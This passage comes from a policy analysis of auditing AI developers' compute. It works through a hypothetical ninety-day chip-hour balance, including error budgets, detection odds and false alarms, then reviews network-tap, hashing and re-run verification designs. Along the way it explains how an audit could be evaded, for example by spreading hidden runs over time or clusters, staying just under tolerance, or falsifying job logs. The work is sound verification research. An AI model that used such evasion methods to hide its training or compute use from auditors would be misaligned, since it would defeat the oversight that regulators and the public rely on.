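There is also no agreed equivalent of 8 kg for training agents. Nuclear experts dispute the 8 kg figure itself. Cochran and colleagues have argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller, and Lovett mentioned that some bomb designs might need only 2 to 3 kg of plutonium. But unlike the material needed for a given bomb design, the compute needed to train an equally effective agent falls each time somebody publishes better software, so the range of 500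 to 10,000 H100-hours for the smallest run that matters will keep falling. If σ stays the same, an alarm rule that catches such a run this year may miss an equally effective one next year.

There is also little time to detect a violation. DeepSWE's training took six days, so a monthly balance might reveal a similar run only after the developer had finished training the agent.

The case for accounting for compute at all rests on a different comparison, which Baker and colleagues make in an appendix, between chips and the other resources that AI needs. They compare how specialised each resource is for large-scale AI and how large its physical footprint is, because specialisation and a large footprint both make inspections less intrusive.

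| Resource | Specialised for large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| High-end AI chips | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Water for cooling | No | Varies |

Chips are the only resource that an inspector can both find relatively easily and monitor without examining much unrelated activity. A large data centre, for example, is easier to find than a copied dataset. These advantages apply to the fleet as a whole and help much less with finding one run inside it. A run of 10,000 chip-hours is 0.07% of what 20,000 chips deliver in 30 days, a slightly smaller share than 8 kg is of Rokkasho's yearly plutonium.

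Frequent balances are easier in a data centre than in a plutonium plant, which has to stop for a full inventory. Software can record each chip's activity every few seconds without interrupting the work. As with process monitoring, though, most of these records come from the operator, and a developer can keep each day's discrepancy small by spreading a run over several months.

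## A worked audit of one developer over ninety days

This developer is hypothetical, but most of its figures are modeled on the cases above. It runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the mid-October price of an H100 as $2.74 per chip-hour. At that price, the developer uses about $118 million of computing. During the 90 days it trains one large model, improves it with reinforcement learning, runs thousands of experiments and serves customers.

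The largest developers have far bigger fleets, and outsiders know their size only roughly. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 is the equivalent of 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100s. That interval spans 940,000 H100 equivalents, 47 times the size of the example fleet, so an audit has to start with inspectors counting the chips on site.

### The error budget

The auditor calculates how many chip-hours each declared activity should have taken and how far off each estimate might be, which the table gives as a standard deviation. Initially, the expected values add up to the measured total, so the remainder is zero.

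| Activity | Expected chip-hours | Error | Error in chip-hours | Main reason for the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3.0 million | 5% | 150,000 | Restarts, faulty parts and heat lower utilization |
| Declared reinforcement learning | 1.0 million | 30% | 300,000 | Utilization changes as rollouts get longer |
| Experiments | 15.0 million | 10% | 1.5 million | Thousands of different jobs, many of which failed |
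| Serving users | 20.0 million | 7.5% | 1.5 million | Bills show the tokens but not how efficiently the chips produced them |
| Idle time | 4.2 million | 10% | 420,000 | Waiting chips and lightly loaded chips are hard to tell apart |
| Total | 43.2 million | | | |

Research and serving each get about half of the working chip-hours, as at OpenAI in 2025. The final run, including its reinforcement learning, takes 21% of the research compute, close to MiniMax's share. Pre-training is slightly larger than DeepSeek-V3's, and the reinforcement learning falls between the two estimates for MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

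The error percentages are judgements, and they are optimistic about what the auditor can measure. Epoch AI's range of 1% to 10% utilization would leave a tenfold uncertainty in the figure for reinforcement learning, so an error of 30% is realistic only if the auditor times sample steps on the developer's own cluster. The figure for serving likewise requires the auditor to test the serving software. Kimpson and colleagues found that an idle chip draws more power just after heavy work than when it is cold, which makes idle time harder to measure with a power meter.

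These errors cover only honest mistakes, not false entries in the developer's logs.

### Independent and shared errors

If the five errors are independent, they partly cancel:

total error² = sum of (each error)²

This gives 2.19 million chip-hours, or 5.1% of the total. Experiments and serving each contribute 47% of the squared error, and pre-training contributes less than 1%.

But the errors probably have common causes. The same engineers write the software for training and serving, the same network connects the chips, and the auditor may use one measurement of chip speed for every activity. Taking more measurements of a single job may not help either. Kimpson and colleagues, in their work on facility power, cite evidence from a production cluster that slowdowns tend to last for a whole job instead of varying from step to step.

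If ρ is the correlation between two errors, the formula becomes

total error² = sum of (each error)² + 2 × sum over pairs of (ρ × first error × second error)

In the next table, ρ is the same for every pair of the four working activities, and the idle-time error is assumed to be independent. The last column uses the alarm rule from nuclear accounting, under which a diversion must be 3.3 standard deviations to have a 95% chance of detection at a 5% false-alarm rate.

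| Assumption | Total error | Share of all chip-hours | Smallest run found with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, ρ = 0 | 2.19 million | 5.1% | 7.2 million |
| Partly shared, ρ = 0.5 | 2.90 million | 6.7% | 9.6 million |
| Fully shared, ρ = 1 | 3.48 million | 8.0% | 11.4 million |

Partly shared errors therefore increase the total uncertainty by a third. The rest of the example uses ρ = 0.5. This value is also a judgement, because an auditor would need records from many honest audits to estimate it.

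Wrongly assuming independence would mostly hurt honest developers. The auditor would set the tolerance at 3.6 million chip-hours instead of the correct 4.8 million, which would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 11%.

Suppose the declared work explains only 39.2 million chip-hours, leaving a remainder of 4.0 million. An auditor who assumes independent errors would raise an alarm over this remainder, while one who assumes partly shared errors would not.

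### Which runs the audit would find

A run of 9.6 million chip-hours would occupy 4,400 chips for the full 90 days. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for runs of roughly this scale, but the runs that train agents are much smaller.

| Hidden run of the same size as | Chip-hours | Chance of an alarm | Total error needed for 95% detection | Largest fleet in which a 6.7% error is small enough |
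|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro's reinforcement learning, at $2 per chip-hour | 1,310,000 | 12% | 0.92% | 2,700 chips |
| The same run, if it shared 4,000 chips with Flash | 435,000 | 7% | 0.31% | 910 chips |
| All the training from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 | 147,000 | 6% | 0.10% | 310 chips |
| DeepSWE | 9,216 | 5% | 0.006% | 19 chips |

An honest developer also triggers an alarm 5% of the time, so the auditor learns almost nothing about the last three runs. Even the largest run in the table raises the chance of an alarm only from 5% to 12%.

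At least for agent training, this developer could not meet Scher and Thiergart's standard, which is that the unverified chip-hours must be too few for a violation. An unverified remainder just below the tolerance of 4.8 million chip-hours would be enough for three runs like MiMo-V2.6-Pro's at the $2 price, or more than 500 like DeepSWE's.

The conversion from dollars makes the first row uncertain. At $2.74 per chip-hour, MiMo-V2.6-Pro's $2.62 million would have paid for 956,000 chip-hours, and the auditor would need a total error of 0.67%. EconoTimes also gives a median advertised price of $3.53, which lowers the figures to 742,000 chip-hours and 0.52%. Prices change quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% by May of this year. An auditor should therefore state the tolerance in chip-hours and name the type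 of chip, and never state it in dollars.

The closest published counterpart to this error budget comes from Kimpson and colleagues, who calculated that somebody could hide at most 5.9% of capacity from power readings combined with several other checks. If that limit held for this fleet, it would be 2.5 million chip-hours at full speed, or 6.4 million at 40% utilization. It can't replace the standard deviation in the alarm rule because it is an upper limit. But some of the room for hiding is certainly real, since the researchers found a schedule of work that hides at least 41% of capacity when the other checks are absent.

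### Larger and smaller fleets

If the percentage error stays at 6.7%, the smallest detectable run is always about 22% of the fleet's chip-hours.

| Fleet | Chips | Chip-hours in 90 days | Smallest run found with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer | 1,000 | 2.16 million | 480,000 |
| Worked example | 20,000 | 43.2 million | 9.6 million |
| Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis | 300,000 | 648 million | 143 million |
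| OpenAI at the end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 3.8 billion | 830 million |

The last two rows are in H100 equivalents. At OpenAI's scale, the audit could miss a run more than four times as large as Epoch AI's middle estimate for GPT-4.5.

A larger fleet runs more jobs, so its independent errors average out better and the percentage error might fall somewhat, but the shared errors would remain. To find a run of 1.31 million chip-hours at OpenAI, the auditor would need a total error of about 0.01%.

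Fleets are also growing faster than audits are likely to improve. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, so an auditor would have had to cut the percentage error by about three quarters that year to keep detecting runs of the same size.

### What each improvement buys

Each row below changes one thing in the example, except one that combines two changes. Itemizing the experiments lowers their error from 10% to 3%, because the auditor can calculate the compute for each job above a threshold. Metering the service lowers its error from 7.5% to 2%, because the auditor measures how many chip-hours the serving software needs for a given number of tokens. Both reductions are assumptions about what these measures could achieve.

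| Change | Total error for the fleet | Smallest run found with 95% probability | Honest 90-day periods with an alarm, if each balance has a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 9.6 million | 5% |
| Itemized experiments | 4.8% | 6.9 million | 5% |
| Metered serving | 4.7% | 6.7 million | 5% |
| Itemized experiments and metered serving | 2.6% | 3.7 million | 5% |
| A separate balance for each of ten clusters | 6.7% | 1.2 to 3.9 million, if the run stays in one cluster | 40% |
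| A separate balance for each month | 6.7% | 3.6 to 6.3 million, if the run takes place within one month | 14% |

Itemizing and metering help about equally, and doing both helps much more than doing either alone, because when only one of the two large errors shrinks, the other still dominates the total. Better figures for pre-training would help little. Even perfect knowledge of pre-training utilization would lower the smallest detectable run only from 9.6 million to 9.3 million chip-hours.

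Balancing each cluster separately detects the smallest runs in the table, because a hidden job uses a larger share of the compute of 2,000 chips than of 20,000. The lower figure in the range applies if the percentage error is the same in every cluster. The higher figure applies if the clusters' errors are independent, which makes the percentage error larger in each cluster than in the fleet as a whole. Both figures include a stricter alarm threshold that keeps the overall false-alarm rate across all ten balances at 5%.

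But these balances lose their advantage if the developer spreads the run over all ten clusters. The auditor also has to know where each part of each declared job ran. That is easy for a pre-training run in one building, but harder for reinforcement learning like that of Composer 2, whose rollouts ran in several places.

Monthly balances help less. A developer can get around them by spreading a run over all three months. They also take more work, and Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost of checking typically rises roughly in proportion to its frequency. Their main benefit is that the auditor might learn of a large run after one month instead of three.

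Separate balances raise the most false alarms if the auditor keeps the old threshold for each one. Ten clusters over three months give the auditor 30 balances to test. If their errors were independent, 79% of honest developers would face at least one alarm every 90 days. Itemizing and metering add no tests, but they can still cause false alarms if the auditor overestimates how much they reduce error. If the auditor assumes a 3% error for itemized experiments and the true error is still 10%, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 12%.

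An auditor with frequent readings can limit false alarms with a running score, as in nuclear accounting. Kimpson and colleagues tried this on simulated facility power, divided into five-minute windows. For each window they work out *p*, roughly the share of honest windows that look at least as much like training as the one observed. They then multiply the score by

1 ÷ (2 × √*p*)

The score starts at 1. A window with a *p* of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, and an ordinary one with a *p* of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.7. The auditor raises an alarm when the score passes 1,000, which takes at least five windows in a row with a *p* of 0.01. In theory, the chance of a false alarm stays below 1 in 1,000 however long the auditor watches. There were three false alarms in 2,000 simulated honest days.

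The same score could combine compute balances, but it would be slow. With monthly balances, an alarm would take five suspicious months at a limit of 1,000, or two at a limit of 20, which corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate. The false-alarm guarantee also fails if an error carries over from one month to the next. An honest developer whose software is slower than the auditor assumes would look suspicious every month, and its score would keep rising.

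### Why most alarms may be innocent

A 5% false-alarm rate doesn't mean that 95% of alarms are real. The share of real alarms also depends on how common violations are:

share of alarms that are real = (*v* × *d*) ÷ (*v* × *d* + (1 − *v*) × *f*)

Here *v* is the share of audits in which the developer has hidden a run, *d* is the chance of detecting the run, and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Suppose inspectors carry out 1,000 audits and the developer has hidden a large run in 10 of them. If *d* is 95% and *f* is 5%, they get on average 9.5 real alarms from those 10 audits and 49.5 false alarms from the other 990, so only about 16% of the alarms are real.

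| Audits with a hidden run, out of 1,000 | Size of the run in chip-hours | Alarm threshold *k* | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 million | 1.65 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 100 | 9.6 million | 1.65 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 10 | 1.31 million | 1.65 | 1.2 | 49.5 | 2% |
| 10 | 9.6 million | 3 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 82% |

Nobody knows how often developers would cheat. Effective audits would make cheating rarer, so a smaller share of their alarms would be real.

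A higher threshold makes most alarms real, as the last row shows, but the auditor then misses nearly four of the ten hidden runs. A second check is usually better. Suppose the auditor follows up every alarm in the first row with a check that clears 90% of the honest developers and still flags 90% of those with hidden runs. About 8.6 real alarms and 5 false ones remain, so 63% of the remaining alarms are real.

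A follow-up check works only if it has different errors from the first. If the auditor repeats the balance with the same assumed utilization, an honest developer with slow software will fail again. The follow-up should therefore use evidence such as repair records, re-run jobs or interviews.

### Responding to an alarm

Baker and colleagues propose a graded response. To see how it might work here, suppose the audit leaves 6.0 million chip-hours unexplained, above the 4.8 million tolerance.

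The auditor first asks for an explanation. The alarm could have many innocent causes, especially if it came from a sensor. A developer could set off a power monitor like Kimpson's just by adding a type of job that is missing from the reference recordings. The facility-level detector can also mistake regularly spaced customer requests for training. Baker and colleagues point to arms control, where permanent commissions of experts from both sides have helped settle such questions promptly.

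The developer gives two reasons. A network fault slowed 4,000 chips by 20% for 30 days, which wasted 576,000 chip-hours. The developer also launched a faster version of its product, which runs small batches and, by the developer's estimate, used 1.9 million chip-hours more than the auditor expected.

The auditor next checks the records. Repair logs and network measurements can confirm the fault. To check the faster product, the auditor can compare its billed tokens with the chips assigned to it, then time the software on a few servers. If both explanations hold up, about 3.5 million chip-hours remain.

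That is below the tolerance, but this alone is not enough to close the case, because a developer that had hidden a run would have to explain only 1.2 million of the 6.0 million chip-hours to get below it. The auditor should check each explanation as carefully as the original declaration, and look more closely at the activities that still have the largest gaps.

In the third step, the auditor re-runs a random sample of jobs. Suppose the developer's 15 million chip-hours of experiments consist of 10,000 jobs of 1,500 chip-hours each, and some of the entries are false. The table shows how many jobs the auditor would have to sample for a 95% chance of picking at least one false entry.

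| Chip-hours hidden behind false entries | Number of false entries | Jobs to sample |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | About 2,330 | 12 |
| 1.31 million | About 870 | 33 |
| 9,216 | About 6 | About 3,900 |

Sampling is much better than the balance at finding a run like MiMo-V2.6-Pro's, as long as a re-run reliably exposes a false entry. If the auditor repeats 1% of each job, checking 33 jobs takes only about 500 chip-hours. A run like DeepSWE's is still hard to find, because the auditor would have to sample more than a third of all jobs. The method also fails if the false entries are in the service log instead of among the experiments, so the auditor would have to sample customer accounts as well.

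During such an investigation, Baker and colleagues would raise the sampling rate only for the suspicious part of the company. This keeps routine audits affordable, and the added trouble of an investigation gives developers a reason to keep good records.

If the samples reveal false entries, or the developer can't produce the data to repeat a job, the auditor moves on to inspection. Employees who already have access to the work examine the declarations first. More people are then brought in as needed, up to inspectors who read the code, a final step that gives up the secrecy the earlier ones protect. A pause in the use of the chips, which Baker and colleagues reserve for extreme cases, would cost this developer about $1.3 million a day at $2.74 per chip-hour and cut off its customers.

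They also suggest partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, for findings that remain ambiguous. Without such penalties, a developer could stay just under the tolerance in every audit and accumulate about 19 million undeclared chip-hours a year. But an honest developer with inefficient software would also have a large remainder in every audit, so the auditor would have to re-run enough of the developer's jobs to tell the two cases apart before imposing any penalty.

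## Recording individual workloads: designs from Oxford and MIRI

In the worked audit, re-running a sample of jobs could catch runs that the balance of chip-hours missed. But the developer wrote the list of jobs and could have changed it before the auditor arrived. Some researchers would instead have monitoring devices record every job while it runs.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a complete system of this kind for an agreement between rival states. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in April, describes the recording device in more detail.

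### Why totals may not be enough

Cankaya expects that an auditor could not detect secret AI development from a model's total training FLOP, or from the split between training and inference. The draft lists rules that states might agree on, which could require developers to report every model during and after training, get approval before using it even internally, and keep it from being used for fraud or covert influence campaigns. Two companies with identical totals could differ in whether they follow each of these rules.

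Cankaya does not test this judgement, but the figures for agents support it. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's reinforcement learning barely changed the model's total FLOP, and more than half of its cost was inference. Totals work better for a rule, such as the EU's threshold, that limits only very large training runs.

### From network traffic to a re-run

The MIRI system works in five steps:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. They calculate a hash of each portion, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if any bit of the data changes.
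2. The taps send only the hashes to the auditor. The developer keeps the data and writes a manifest stating what each portion was, such as the answer to a particular request.
3. The auditor later picks hashes at random. For each one, the developer supplies the original data, the model and the settings to a sealed group of computers inside its own building.
4. Those computers check the data against the hash, repeat the work and compare the results. They can also search the text for forbidden uses.
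5. Only a short verdict leaves the building.

Because the auditor already holds the hashes, the developer can't rewrite a record after learning the auditor has chosen it. The search in the fourth step could also expose misleading labels, which ordinary re-runs miss.

Scher and Thiergart propose re-running work in a data centre that both sides trust. Cankaya considers this unrealistic between rival states, because nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The sealed room in the MIRI design therefore holds at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the developer, one by the auditor and one by a third party. The room releases a verdict only if all the sets agree. Each party can use a fast AI chip it doesn't trust for the heavy calculations, as long as it gives the chip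 only the inputs and not the claimed result, which the chip could otherwise simply repeat.

A developer that can't produce data matching a hash fails the check outright. A re-run that gives a different result is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault.

The Oxford paper uses an example to show how the hashes relate to customers' requests. Suppose each hash covers 150 network packets, each packet carries one token, and two prompts receive answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the other 40. To reproduce the first hash, the developer must supply both prompts and both answers. Hashing every packet separately would create an enormous number of hashes, while using one hash for a whole month would force the auditor to repeat a month of work.

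Cankaya and colleagues cover only the recording. They leave others to re-run the workloads, judge whether they were legal, guard the building and search for unknown data centres. They place their taps only where data enters and leaves the data centre, so if a developer generates rollouts and updates the weights in the same building, neither the rollouts nor the new weights pass through a tap.

The MIRI design narrows this gap by putting taps around groups of a few hundred chips that do inference, so rollouts would cross a tap on their way to the training cluster. To monitor the updates as well, the auditor would need a perimeter around the whole training cluster or taps on the very fast links inside it.

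### How many records to check

If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the auditor re-runs *n* of them, chosen at random, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of records are false, 100 checks have a 63% chance of catching one and 300 checks have a 95% chance. If 0.1% are false, the chances drop to 10% and 26%. The total number of records doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than *n*. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of the MIRI design, gives the approximation that if *n* checks find nothing wrong, the auditor can be 95% sure that *f* is below 3 ÷ *n*.

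The next table applies the formula to the developer in the worked audit, whose chips delivered 43.2 million chip-hours. It assumes that every record covers the same amount of chip time, that the developer recorded the hidden run as something else, and that a re-run always exposes a false record.

| Hidden run of the same size as | False records | Chance of detection with 300 checks | With 3,000 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
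|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro's reinforcement learning, at $2 per chip-hour | 3.0% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 98 |
| The same run, if it shared 4,000 chips with Flash | 1.0% | 95% | Over 99.9% | 300 |
| All the training from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 | 0.34% | 64% | Over 99.9% | 880 |
| DeepSWE | 0.021% | 6% | 47% | 14,000 |
| Smallest run that noticeably improves an agent | 0.0012% | 0.3% | 3% | 259,000 |

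The balance of chip-hours had only a 12% chance of catching the largest of these runs. Catching DeepSWE's run would take 14,000 checks, which is practical if each record is small. If each record covers one chip-minute of work, re-running them would take about 230 chip-hours, plus the time to set up each check. In the worked audit, the auditor had to sample about 3,900 whole jobs to find the same run, which would take 58,500 chip-hours even if only 1% of each job were re-run.

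Having each record cover a small unit of work matters most when few jobs are false. If a developer files records of 10,000 whole jobs and one is false, the chance of picking the false one is *n* ÷ 10,000, so the auditor would have to check 9,500 jobs to be 95% sure of catching it. The formula no longer applies, because *n* can't be small compared with the total. If each record covers a chip-minute instead, that one job becomes thousands of false records.

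Each additional check is also another chance to accuse an honest developer. If one honest re-run in 10,000 fails to match, 300 checks produce at least one mismatch 3% of the time, but 14,000 checks do so 75% of the time. Cankaya points out that an auditor can't tell from a mismatch alone whether the cause was cheating, a memory error or a mistake in the checking software. An auditor who wants to find small runs therefore needs honest re-runs to match almost without exception.

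### Reproducing a result exactly

AI chips round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the chip and the software, and often on how many requests the chip processes together. Outputs can therefore look random when they aren't, as Cankaya found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026). On Nvidia chips running ordinary software, results matched to the last bit when five things stayed the same:

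- the type of chip;
- the software versions;
- the exact weights;
- the way the developer divided the model among chips;
- the batch size.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the developer has to log just one extra number each time the model runs. The exceptions were some models with compressed weights, whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

The auditor doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In a test on one part of a 4-billion-parameter model, the program correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values.

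For a model with 100 billion active parameters, Cankaya calculates that checking 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each takes 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. About three server processors could do this in a day, or thirty if imitating the rounding makes the work ten times slower. At the slower speed, checking 3,200 agent sessions of 100,000 tokens each in a day would need about 460 processors, and more once attention is included.

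These results apply only to inference. Software for the backward pass often adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Alternatives with a fixed order exist, and Cankaya reports that leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable.

The size of some workloads is a harder problem. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's reinforcement learning had only 30 updates, so repeating one would take between 6,300 and 19,000 chip-hours. Even the lower figure is two-thirds of the chip-hours in DeepSWE's whole training run. *If you can't trust then verify* warns that repeating a stretch of ordinary training could occupy an entire data centre. It suggests that audits might be easier with newer methods in which groups of chips train independently and only occasionally exchange results, because the auditor could repeat one group's work.

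### Tying rollouts to weight updates

Rollouts take much less compute to check than updates, and one project has checked them during a real training run. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with rollouts from outside contributors' computers. Since almost anyone could join, the company had to confirm that each rollout came from the right version of the model.

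The contributors' software saved a fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens, which slowed generation by about 1%. A trusted computer then ran the finished text through the model and compared the resulting values with the fingerprints. Checking can be up to 100 times as fast as generation, because the model reads all the tokens at once. Checking only a random sample can reduce the work further.

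*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes the fingerprint, which stores the 128 largest values in compressed form because rounding affects large values least. The comparison allows small differences, so the checker can use a different type of chip. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or number format and raised no false alarms.

Each fingerprint takes 258 bytes. Storing the fingerprints for the 81 to 111 billion tokens in MiMo-V2.6-Pro's rollouts would take at most 0.9 terabytes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a similar check that needs 4 bytes per token, about half as much.

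Records like these could let an auditor check whether a developer had trained on a particular piece of generated text. Total compute can't reveal this, because generating the text takes the same number of FLOP whether or not the developer trains on it. For each update, the developer would list the hashes of the starting weights, the new weights and every rollout it used. The same records would cover customers' sessions that a company like Cursor later uses for training. The auditor could also count the discarded rollouts, a number missing from Xiaomi's recipe, because they would appear in the inference records but in no update.

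*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) puts this kind of record into practice for reinforcement learning. Every action in the environment and every weight update becomes an entry in one chain:

new hash = hash of (previous hash + new entry)

If anyone alters an entry, every later hash changes. The paper cautions that such a record does not certify the original training process. The chain can prove that nobody changed an entry afterwards, but an entry could have been false from the start, so the auditor still has to re-run some of the work.

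The paper's checker also repeats each step in the environment and requires an identical response. If a tool or website can't reproduce its response, the auditor could still check the model's part of an agentic rollout by giving the model the recorded responses.

Prime Intellect also had an easier task than an auditor would, because although it distrusted the contributors, it computed the updates itself. In an audit, the developer controls both parts of the process, so the auditor has to receive the fingerprints as soon as the software creates them.

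### Checking that no chip time is missing

A random sample can only include recorded work, so an auditor has to count FLOP to find unrecorded work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that a developer both verify all of its workloads and show that their FLOP add up to the data centres' total capacity.

The Oxford design depends on the same reasoning. According to Cankaya and colleagues, enough successful checks would give the auditor confidence because the chips would have had no time left for hidden work. This holds only if the auditor knows how long the recorded work took. Accounting for compute also makes records harder to fake. Baker and colleagues note that generating a convincing fake takes compute, and accounting limits how much a developer has available for it.

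The records would also make the count more accurate. An auditor who had the batch size for every pass would no longer need to assume one utilization figure for a whole service. Re-runs on the same type of chip would provide timings. Cankaya suggests simulating how busy each chip's memory and processors should have been and comparing the result with the number of tokens the chip produced.

But even if better records reduced the error for the whole fleet from 6.7% to 1%, the auditor couldn't reliably detect less than 1.4 million chip-hours of missing work. The taps or physical sensors would have to catch smaller amounts. Kimpson and colleagues note, though, that a power meter alone can't confirm that the declared work took place.

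### Cost, readiness and customers' data

Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept the MIRI system only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, also by Cankaya, estimates that taps at the outer boundary would cost under 0.01% of the data centre's price. Taps on internal traffic would cost 0.2% to 1.5%, even though they would record only samples.

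Storage adds to this. The Oxford paper assumes 100,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens per second, with each token in its own 200-byte message. A year of messages would fill 1,260 petabytes, which would take about €22.5 million in hard drives. For the developer in the worked audit, 90 days of messages at the same rate per GPU would fill 62 petabytes and cost €1.1 million, about 1% of the value of its computing. This estimate is deliberately high, because the developer could store only the tokens and rebuild the messages later.

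Almost all of these costs were calculated rather than measured. The only speed the Oxford team measured was that of a software simulation, which handled 39 million bits per second. The data centre in their example would send out about 8,000 times as much. Specialised chips should be able to handle that rate, since stock exchanges already use them to record trading traffic, but neither team has built the device. Cankaya wants a system that could be in place within weeks or months, but some internal links use copper cable, and taps for those would take at least a year to reach manufacturing.

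An audit of totals could start much sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that a cloud company add up each customer's jobs and compare the total with the chip-hours it billed. No one would have to read or keep any customer's text.

Recording workloads is more intrusive, although the text never leaves the developer's building. The developer must keep customers' prompts and answers for as long as the agreement requires, including ones it might otherwise delete, and computers controlled by the auditor will read a sample. The hashes can also reveal very short messages. If a hash covers a single token, the auditor can hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by putting at least 10 tokens in each message or about 100 packets under each hash.

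A regulator concerned mainly with agents could combine the two approaches by auditing totals for the whole company and requiring fingerprints only for declared reinforcement learning. Judging by INTELLECT-2, this would slow generation by about 1%, and the auditor could check the number and length of the rollouts instead of taking them from the recipe. The fingerprints would not cover ordinary use by customers, so the auditor would still have to estimate how many chip-hours that needed.
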